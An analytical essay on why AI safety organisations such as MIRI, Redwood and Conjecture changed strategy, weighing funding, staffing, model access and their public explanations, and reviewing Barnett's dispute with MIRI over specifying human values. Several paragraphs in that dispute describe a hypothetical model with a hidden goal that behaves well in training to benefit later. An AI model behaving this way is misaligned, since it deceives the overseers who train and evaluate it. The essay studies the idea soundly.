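| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
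| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |

Many of these figures are best guesses. The Longview forecast, for example, doubles the figure for the first half of the year. Some money may also be counted twice. Even so, funding on this scale can't explain changes in strategy that organizations made between 2020 and 2024, unless they expected it.

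The *Genealogy* dataset also suggests that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is doubtful, because its itemized grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, less than Coefficient alone gave in 2025 by the *Bulletin*'s count. Its figure of roughly $1 million for interpretability grants is also too low, since Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in a single grant in 2023.

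### Whether the funders changed their minds

If a foundation revises its beliefs and its grantees follow the money, someone has still updated, but it was the foundation.

Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's approach long before GPT-3. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations", because it was not convinced that MIRI's research was worth more than other directions and had trouble judging its technical quality. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) nevertheless announced a larger grant, of $3.75 million over three years. The foundation's doubts alone are therefore a poor guide to where its money went.

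Open Philanthropy also focused on neural networks before ChatGPT. Its call for proposals, which closed in January 2022, covered only scenarios in which advanced AI "systems are built out of large neural networks". Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years to measure risks, improve human feedback, study the insides of networks or make models more honest. Research on idealized agents did not fit any of these four directions. The grants totaled $16.6 million, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, nearly all at universities.

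In 2025 Berger wrote that he had come to think the foundation had spent too slowly on technical safety, partly because it struggled to hire senior people and partly because its earlier technical grants had been disappointing. On the grants, he wrote that "we didn't update fast enough on how AI progress was changing the potential returns". More capable models now let researchers test specific predictions about dangerous AI, and he expected the returns to keep growing.

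The new view led Open Philanthropy to call for about $40 million of research over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* listed 21 areas, most of them experiments on language models, and offered funding that ranged from quick grants for API credits to seed money for new organizations. It set a high bar for conceptual work and for entirely new plans to align superintelligence. But Open Philanthropy especially wanted to fund work on estimating the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling, which is close to what ARC was already doing. The list also included theory about why models generalize as they do, a question near Timaeus's work. Theorists therefore had a chance of funding if they studied trained networks. The former MIRI researchers, who worked on idealized agents, had less to offer this funder, which may help explain why they raised so little.

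### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund, which spent Sam Bankman-Fried's money, opened in February 2022. By June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). By August perhaps $32 million had gone to AI safety, though that estimate may include grants that were never paid. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that Anthropic also received $500 million of FTX money.

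FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the Future Fund's staff had just resigned, writing that they were "devastated" to leave many promised grants unpaid. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge a month earlier, relying on a promised $158,000. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, and he left when he couldn't. People who had already been paid worried that they might have to return the money, because American courts can recall payments made within 90 days before a bankruptcy.

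Organizations with other funders coped with FTX's collapse more easily. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return its $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. It had spent little of the grant, and other donors were happy to cover the shortfall. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant to ARC for the same amount. The collapse had no visible effect on ARC's research.

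The indirect effect may have been larger. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the areas that FTX had also funded, but promised in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* to honour existing grants and protect core grantees from harmful disruption. After about a month, a stricter standard replaced the pause. Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that staff had ranked nearly all of the foundation's relevant grants from the previous 18 months. About 40% of the money would have met the new standard outright, and about 70% under certain conditions. Besides the loss of FTX, he cited the fall in Meta's share price and the growing number of good applicants. He still expected total spending to hold steady or rise.

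Any group that needed a new grant in the winter of 2022–23 had reason to worry. If money drove the changes in strategy, several should have come in those months, and two did. Redwood began to doubt its interpretability work in December 2022, and Conjecture, which had Bankman-Fried among its backers, announced a new direction in February. Both also reported disappointing research, so the dates alone can't separate the two causes. Apollo's case is better evidence of a funder's influence. Open Philanthropy backed it in June 2023, after raising its standard for grants, which suggests that it preferred a new evaluator with no track record to much of what it used to fund. A funder can change a field by deciding which groups get started, without persuading anyone to change their research.

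### MIRI as a test case

MIRI had plenty of money at each turning point. In April 2020, it announced a two-year, $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest it had received until then (MIRI, 2020). Together with the rest of an earlier grant, this covered about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. MIRI gave up its main research programme eight months later.

MIRI still received large donations after admitting failure. Five months after Soares's verdict, its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The investor's terms let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. MIRI could therefore count on a large part of its budget for years, whatever it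 decided to work on.

By the end of 2024, MIRI had turned to communication and policy. It had $16 million, enough for just over two years. MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of its alignment research donors would fund the new work. It thought the simpler message might attract more support, but that it would have to scale back drastically if support fell. If MIRI had changed its strategy to raise money, it would have wanted to know first how many of those donors would keep giving.

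The new strategy also reduced MIRI's reserves. In December 2025, MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million. Its middle budget projection for 2026 was $8 million, so the reserves would last about fifteen months, well short of the two years it aims for. It aimed to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports about 350 donors. The 155 previous donors gave 62% of the money from individuals, an average of about $7,200 each, compared with $3,500 for new donors. Many old supporters evidently accepted the change, though the figures do not show how many had stopped giving.

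Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave it $10 million. Together with the December fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI does not seem to have planned on them when it shifted from mathematics to outreach, because they came two years after it announced that strategy and it had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money.

MIRI's reserves let it spend 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan without holding a fundraiser, which few organizations could have done. The reserves gave it the freedom to change strategy, but they don't explain why it chose outreach.

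This argument doesn't apply to groups without such a financial cushion. Redwood had received nearly all its money from one foundation, Apollo launched with a shortfall in its first-year budget, and Conjecture needed investors. When a group depends on its next grant, a funder who doubts a programme can end it before the researchers have made up their own minds about it.

### Staff and salaries

Rough estimates from 2023 put median pay at $360,000 at Anthropic, $290,000 at OpenAI, $200,000 at DeepMind and $150,000 at Conjecture. Including office space, computing and other expenses, an Anthropic researcher cost around $600,000 a year, so Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to ARC would have paid for about one. The median AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individuals, was $25,000.

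Differences this large help explain why people take jobs at labs, but they explain less about what nonprofits decide to study. If losing senior staff caused pivots, groups should change course after their leaders leave. But ARC kept its programme after Christiano left, and FAR.AI continued after Perez's departure. OpenAI's Superalignment team fits the staffing explanation better, since it closed the same week that both of its leaders resigned. However, Leike had complained about the company's priorities before then, so the resignations may have been a result of those priorities.

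The supply of junior researchers is a plausible explanation for the new nonprofits. By 2024, the MATS training programme was taking more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, most of whom could contribute to an experiment on a language model sooner than to a theory of idealized agents. Experienced people were much scarcer. Open Philanthropy failed to find a senior outsider to run its technical grants and appointed someone from its own staff, and Berger listed the difficulty of hiring among the reasons it had spent so little. Because the shortage of staff also limited grants, the effects of staffing and funding are hard to separate.

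Hiring problems do not explain MIRI's choices well. Agent foundations needed a rarer kind of researcher than the 2017 programme did, so hiring problems should have led MIRI to give up agent foundations first. Instead, MIRI gave up the 2017 programme first and kept its agent foundations team for another three and a half years.

### Access to models

In late 2021, an outside group could download GPT-2 or GPT-J-6B, the latter with about a thirtieth as many parameters as GPT-3. It could also pay OpenAI to fine-tune larger models, and Open Philanthropy offered to cover the cost for its grantees. By 2023, outside groups could also use GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2.

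Better access explains why ARC Evals and Palisade appeared when they did rather than in 2019. It also largely explains why Ought built Elicit, but not why Ought ended its earlier experiments with people. A lack of access doesn't explain why MIRI stayed away from language models, because MIRI could have paid for the access available in 2021 and chose not to build a programme around it.

Money alone can't buy access to unreleased models. Open Philanthropy warned that outside evaluators already faced significant limits and that tighter security at the labs would make access harder to get. Such limits would lead evaluators to negotiate for places inside the companies, as METR and Apollo later did.

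The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close to a controlled comparison. Both had lab salaries, plenty of computing power and some of the best models in the world before and after they gave up the goal of a complete explanation. A shortage of resources therefore can't have forced either team to give it up, though resources may have influenced what they turned to, since each company needed help with its newest models.

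### Which pivots resources explain

| Fit | Change | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The new experimental nonprofits | Models, trainees and start-up grants became available within a few years, and the founders reported no change of view |
| Good | Elicit and Apollo becoming companies | Both wanted to grow faster than donations would allow |
| Good | Individual researchers moving to labs | Higher pay and models that outsiders could not retrain |
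| Partial | Redwood leaving interpretability | A promised grant failed and staff left, but the experiments were cheap and the results poor |
| Partial | Conjecture's cognitive emulation | It needed products and investors, but had also judged its earlier research a disappointment |
| Partial | OpenAI closing Superalignment | The team lost its leaders and reportedly struggled to get computing power |
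| Poor | MIRI ending its research and turning to outreach | Ample reserves, and no assurance that donors would follow |
| Poor | The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic | No loss of money or access before the change |

The Superalignment entry is hard to classify as a resource problem because OpenAI had a great deal of computing power and decided how to divide it. Unlike a nonprofit that can't afford computers, a team whose employer gives them to someone else lacks them because of a decision about priorities, which depends on what the decision-makers believe.

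The judgements about Redwood and Conjecture could change substantially if their budgets and board minutes from the winter of 2022 became public. For MIRI, the most useful documents would be its correspondence with Open Philanthropy about what would happen when the 2020 grant ran out. If the foundation had said privately that it would not renew, MIRI's leaders would have known that their largest institutional donor had lost interest in the research, even though they could afford to continue. Published grants can't settle these questions, and Berger has warned that the foundation's public database is increasingly inaccurate because it generally leaves out other donors' money.

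Rejected applications would be better evidence of funders' influence than successful ones. Nobody outside the foundations knows how many theorists applied for money after 2022 without getting it, or how many rewrote a theoretical proposal as an experiment because they expected a refusal. Karnofsky's ranking of past grants would show how Open Philanthropy compared theory with experiments just as money became tight, but he published only the totals. When a reader asked for the full list, the heads of several organizations said the foundation could reveal their own positions. Another commenter objected that people would treat a grade for one grant as a grade for the whole organization.

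## How openly the groups stated their reasons

Outsiders rarely see a group's budgets or board minutes, but they can compare what each group admitted in public. A group has fully explained a change in its thinking if it names its old view, gives the evidence against it, says it now considers that view wrong or less likely, and shows how this led to its new plan.

Eight groups made the twelve changes below. A group counts as citing new models if it pointed to what GPT-3 or a later model could do. Redwood's experiments on small language models don't count, because the lessons Redwood drew from them were about its own methods.

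| Group | Announced or explained | Change | Main stated reason | Cited new models? | Called an earlier view wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | December 2020 | Dropped its 2017 research programme | Progress | No | Partly: it had lost hope in the project but left the cause open |
| MIRI | January 2024 | Put policy and communication above research | Opportunity | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI | June 2024 | Parted with its agent foundations team | Timing | No | No |
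| Conjecture | November 2022 to February 2023 | Turned to cognitive emulation | Progress | No | Yes, about coordination and funding |
| Redwood | September 2022 | Left the injury classifier for simpler tasks | Progress | No | Partly: it withdrew its claim of success but still trusted the method |
| Redwood | January 2026 | Had left interpretability in 2023 | Progress | No | Yes |
| Ought | From 2020 | Moved from experiments with people to Elicit | Progress | Only later | No |
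| Ought | September 2023 | Turned Elicit into a company | Resources | No | No |
| ARC | September 2023 | Separated from METR | End of incubation | No | No |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Closed the Superalignment team | Closer integration | No | No |
| Google DeepMind interpretability | December 2025 | Gave up full reverse-engineering | Progress | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic interpretability | December 2026 | Turned to near-term safety work | Relevance | Yes | Partly: a full explanation had proved difficult |

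MIRI in January 2024 and DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025 gave all four parts of a full statement. Redwood's leaders did too, about three years after their decision. Conjecture was frank about its old views and poor results in 2022, but Leahy clearly linked the new programme to the earlier dead ends only in 2024. In December 2020, MIRI could not give the last part, a new plan, because it did not have one yet.

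ARC and OpenAI gave none of the four. ARC may have had nothing to admit, since its theorists continued their earlier work and METR kept testing models. OpenAI's silence is harder to excuse, because it had publicly set a four-year goal and then described the end of the team as closer integration.

### Which reasons came up most

Lack of progress was the main stated reason for six of the twelve changes, and five of the eight groups gave it as their main reason at least once. Timing, opportunity, relevance and resources were each the main stated reason for one change. For the remaining two, ARC and OpenAI gave organizational reasons that fit none of these categories.

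Some of these labels are debatable. MIRI's slow progress in 2020 mattered because of a deadline, so its change could be counted under timing. The change by Anthropic's team could be counted under lack of progress, because the team conceded that its old goal had proved difficult. Lack of progress would still be the most common reason in either case.

This is mildly reassuring. Researchers look better if AI sped up than if their work went badly, so groups that chose reasons to protect themselves would probably have blamed timing more often. But most groups that admitted their work had failed did not admit that the reasoning behind it was bad. Soares wrote in 2020 that he didn't know whether the underlying theory was flawed. Redwood still called adversarial training promising in 2022, and Ought did not give up the idea of factored cognition when it ended its experiments. DeepMind's team went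 further and admitted tactical errors. Redwood's leaders eventually agreed that they should not have worked on interpretability at all.

Only MIRI said in an announcement that language models had changed its beliefs about AI itself. Some of its staff were already pessimistic about how easily someone could build dangerous AI, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made them more so. The interpretability teams at DeepMind and, in the update that Lindsey published on 3 December 2026, Anthropic also cited new models, but mainly to explain what was now worth studying.

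One group in eight is few, but most of the others had no such belief to give up. Conjecture worked on language models from the start, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind built them. ARC wants a method that works on any trained network, and Ought's founders had always expected machines to reach human level. MIRI was an exception, because its 2017 programme had looked for a basis for AI other than gradient descent. In December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, MIRI still wanted projects with a real chance of getting the first AGI systems built on "alignable foundations". It did not write, then or in January 2024, that language models had shown its search was aimed at the wrong kind of system.

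### How long the explanations took

Most groups gave their reasons long after the evidence arrived. MIRI told its supporters in December 2019 that its concrete results were disappointing, and a year later it said the programme had largely failed. In the second message, it put off making its case to donors until its plans were "more solid" and promised to report on its new strategy. Its next full strategy statement came three years later and described a change it had made during 2023.

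Redwood took three years to explain why it had left interpretability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave their account in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Five months of that delay came after the recording, because Shlegeris was slow to get it edited.

It is sometimes sensible for a group to wait before announcing doubts about its strategy. Conjecture judged its research after eight months, which was probably too soon to learn much, and a group that announced every doubt would confuse its staff and donors. But while a group waits, other people continue to rely on what it said before.

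### Barnett's case against MIRI

Critics have also accused MIRI of leaving out an update altogether. In January 2024 MIRI treated GPT-4 as bad news, a sign that dangerous AI might be close. Three months earlier, Matthew Barnett had argued on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4 was also good news about a problem MIRI had called hard. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should acknowledge this.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separated three things that are easy to confuse:

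- an AI system understands what people value;
- people have an explicit function they can consult, which rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would;
- a powerful AI system cares about doing well by that function.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that it had always thought making AI care about them would be hard. His argument was about whether people could specify a function that judges how good an outcome is. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. GPT-4 also tended to do what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concluded that specifying human values had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, but he thought nobody had solved the problem of making AI care about them.

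Much of the dispute concerns how to read MIRI's old texts. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device that grants wishes. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. The device can grant that by hurling her out. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, so a safe wish would have to include those things and much else. Barnett took the essay to mean that the hard part is getting all your judgements into the wish.

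He found the same concern in a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he listed was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares then described two critical tasks, designing a good way for the system to learn values and making sure it really pursued what it had learned.

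Barnett's best evidence may be a 2017 article on Arbital, an online reference site, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. According to the article, a function that took a complete physical description of the universe and returned "our true intended notion of value" would probably solve the whole problem of identifying values for a superintelligence. The article added that no formal proposal for something similar had yet survived criticism.

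### MIRI's reply

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part was shaping what it wants. He read the parable as showing how much information developers have to get into an AI's preferences. If human values were simple, a rough method of instilling them might work by luck, but because they are complicated, the method has to be very precise. He compared an AI's knowledge of human values to ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might need but which bring no one closer to perpetual motion, however well they are made.

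In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it and pointing out that the device in the story is not an AI. The last point is weak because, as one reader replied, the device is easy to recognize as a stand-in for AI, and Yudkowsky often wrote parables. The note is also a poor answer to Barnett, who had repeatedly said he was not accusing MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people.

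Soares pointed to the abstract of his 2016 paper on value learning, where he wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Barnett had quoted a different sentence from the same paper, in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Soares and Fallenstein wrote in their agenda that understanding the intended goal is not enough, because people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. Within a few lines of that, they also wrote that spelling out an operator's full intentions for a machine was implausible even for simple tasks, so a system would have to learn them from examples, much as it learns to recognize cats. Language models have since learned a good deal about human intentions in roughly this way, which fits the proposal, though Soares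 and Fallenstein had presented it as an unsolved research problem.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so good with language before it matched people at science, and he said this had changed some of their models of AI. He also thought that MIRI should have been more explicit about the difficulty of making a system pursue the goal its developers chose. But he argued that progress in language was good news for alignment only if it helped with that difficulty. He thought that if Yudkowsky or Soares had ever believed poor language skills were a large part of the problem, it should be easy to find them saying so.

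Barnett cited a 2010 exchange as some support. Someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett took this to mean that Yudkowsky expected AI to master language only just before it became overwhelmingly powerful, too late for that skill to help with alignment. Another reader pointed out that the original remark was about speed. Its author expected AI to go from understanding English to controlling the Earth in less than a few decades, which may still prove right.

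### Does a usable account of human values help?

Barnett thought it did, because developers could refer to the function instead of writing out human values. An instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good takes very little information. A defender of MIRI answered that an instruction to phone a stranger and ask what is good is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Someone else called this a bad analogy because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and knows less about the decision, while a language model's grasp of values could be part of the system that makes the decision.

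Another commenter argued that it is the wrong comparison. Suppose that training favours goals that are simple to describe, given what the model already knows, and that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chance. With invented numbers, let human values take 200 bits, and let some unwanted goal that scores equally well in training take 190. The odds of getting human values are then

1 to 2^(200 − 190) = 1 to 1,024.

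A better model knows more about the world, so the description of human values might shrink to 30 bits and that of the unwanted alternatives to 20. Human values would then be much easier to describe, but the odds would still be 1 to 1,024. GPT-4's understanding helps only if it makes human values simpler relative to the unwanted alternatives.

MIRI's defenders also argued that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to mistakes, but may not correct bad goals. A model whose hidden goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which behaves well because it expects to benefit later, earns the same scores as one whose goal is to help. A critic replied that developers control what training rewards, and can penalize bad behaviour as readily as false statements, with increasingly fine distinctions. This reply addresses bad behaviour that shows up in training, but not a model that behaves well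 for the wrong reasons.

One reader suggested a more practical benefit, that developers could make an AI think in ordinary language that people can read. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this. He called the rise of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because it is hard to see how such systems work inside. He considered the central role of language models a small update in favour, because sentences people understand might play an essential part in an AI's thinking. He stated this change of view in a comment thread, not in a MIRI announcement. Readable reasoning has since proved useful for monitoring, but newer models depend on it less.

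### What each side would need to show

To win the historical argument, Barnett needs old texts in which MIRI treats specifying values as a hard and important problem, separate from making an AI care about them. The standard in those texts must also be one that an ordinary person could meet. Soares's talk comes close, but the Arbital article could mean a far higher standard, because it also discusses the values people would hold if they knew more and reasoned better. Barnett thought such a standard conflicted with Yudkowsky's later statement that he was not asking for perfect alignment. MIRI's defenders need texts from before GPT-3 in which MIRI called a usable value function a minor part of the problem. They mostly offered texts showing that it is not enough for an AI to understand values, which Barnett had already granted.

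To show that MIRI should have become more hopeful, Barnett also needs evidence that such a function would still work when a much more capable system tries to score well on it. He sketched a plan in which developers ask a future model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the reward for training an agent. He gave this general strategy a more than 50% chance of working, provided somebody also solved the problem of making the agent care. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the discussion that this condition sounded like basically the whole alignment problem.

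MIRI's side needs to say what a model could do that would count against its view. Barnett asked Soares for a moral or evaluative task that people can do but that models would still fail at by about 2028. Soares doubted that this would test their disagreement, but he offered a prediction about models trained only on text written up to 1990. He did not expect such a model, if asked what a superintelligent machine should do, to invent an indirect answer like Yudkowsky's, which was roughly that the machine should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. He considered this prediction only loosely related to the ability in question, so it would not settle much.

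Barnett is right, on a fairly narrow historical point, that MIRI's writers sometimes presented specifying values as a serious unsolved problem in its own right, and that language models have made much of it look easier. MIRI is right that its case never depended on AI misunderstanding people. One commenter added that GPT-4's success should not surprise anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's account of where human values come from. The commenter argued that if values come from our genes, they can't contain more information than the genome, and estimated that GPT-4 was about a thousand times larger than the genome.

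Even a full concession would probably not have changed MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky had published a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, and the same commenter thought Barnett had dealt with about half of one. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares focus on a different danger. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, they argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that those drives lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. The essay treats this as a real concern, but a less worrying one for AI of intermediate ability. Soares had made a similar argument from evolution in 2018, so the book doesn't show that MIRI invented a new reason after losing the old one. But the book gives less support to anyone who still worries mainly about AIs that, like the enchanted brooms,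 follow instructions too literally.

### Why stated reasons can mislead

A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but thought careless wording had made it easy to misread. Another reader thought that between 2007 and 2023 nearly everyone in the field had changed their mind about specifying values, many of them when GPT-3 came out, and that some had then forgotten doing so. People find it hard to notice slow changes in their own views. Authors can therefore misremember what they argued in an old essay, and a group may sincerely deny a change of view that is evident in its own publications.

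The same problem affects accounts that people give years later, such as Redwood's. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also had an AI edit their transcript for clarity and only spot-checked the result, so the published wording may differ slightly from what they said.

Groups also write for donors. MIRI admitted failure in the same document in which it reported spending slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and thanked its supporters for about $6.4 million. Because such an admission could reduce donations, it is more believable than a boast. But donors could not check MIRI's explanation, because MIRI kept most of its research private and warned that its public work was unrepresentative. It had a strategic reason for this silence, since it worried about helping others build dangerous AI. Trade secrets and employment disputes can also keep companies silent. OpenAI, for example, dismissed Korbak, Wang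 and Balesni in October 2026 without saying publicly exactly what they had done.

Some changes were never announced. MIRI's leaders once hoped that MIRI, or a project much like it, would build a world-changing friendly AI, and later aimed for a more limited system that could do one decisive task. In a later forum discussion, people had to work out when this happened and disagreed about whether the first plan had been serious. One former insider thought the switch was deliberate and came around 2016, but was unsure of the date.

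Teams that close are especially likely to leave gaps in the record. After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, no one had the job of assessing the team's four-year plan. It is also unclear what became of cognitive emulation at Conjecture after Leahy left. The groups that explained themselves fully had survived and liked to write about their reasoning, so judging the field by them probably makes it look more open than it was.

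### A plan or a confession

One defence of the less forthcoming groups is that an organization owes the public only a plan. Donors and staff need to know what it will do next and why, and they can judge that without a history of its errors. Bourgon took a similar view in January 2024. He did not want old beliefs or strategies to become part of MIRI's identity, and thought it should drop any that turned out to be wrong and move on. Even Barnett thought MIRI's present arguments mattered far more than any mistakes it had made ten years before, although he wanted people to acknowledge when the evidence had changed.

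Admitting failure publicly also takes up senior people's time and gives critics material they can use unfairly. Critics treated Soares's verdict on one programme as a verdict on all of MIRI's theory. OpenAI admitted nothing about the Superalignment plan, so its critics had no similar statement to quote. Groups that notice this difference have a reason to write less about their own failures in future.

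The defence is more convincing for a group that asks little of other people. ARC mostly needs its donors to be patient. MIRI wants governments to halt an industry, partly because of its judgement of how hard alignment is, so officials have good reason to ask how its earlier judgements turned out. One commenter on Barnett's post thought that people who are wrong for long enough should lose their audience until they explain their mistakes or show insight in some other way. That rule is too harsh, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but it helps explain why critics keep asking MIRI for a postmortem.

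Redwood's reasons for leaving interpretability could have helped other researchers choose projects in 2024, whether or not Redwood had any regrets. A few pages on what the group had expected, what happened and which expectations it had dropped would have been enough. DeepMind's interpretability team managed to publish something similar from inside a frontier lab.
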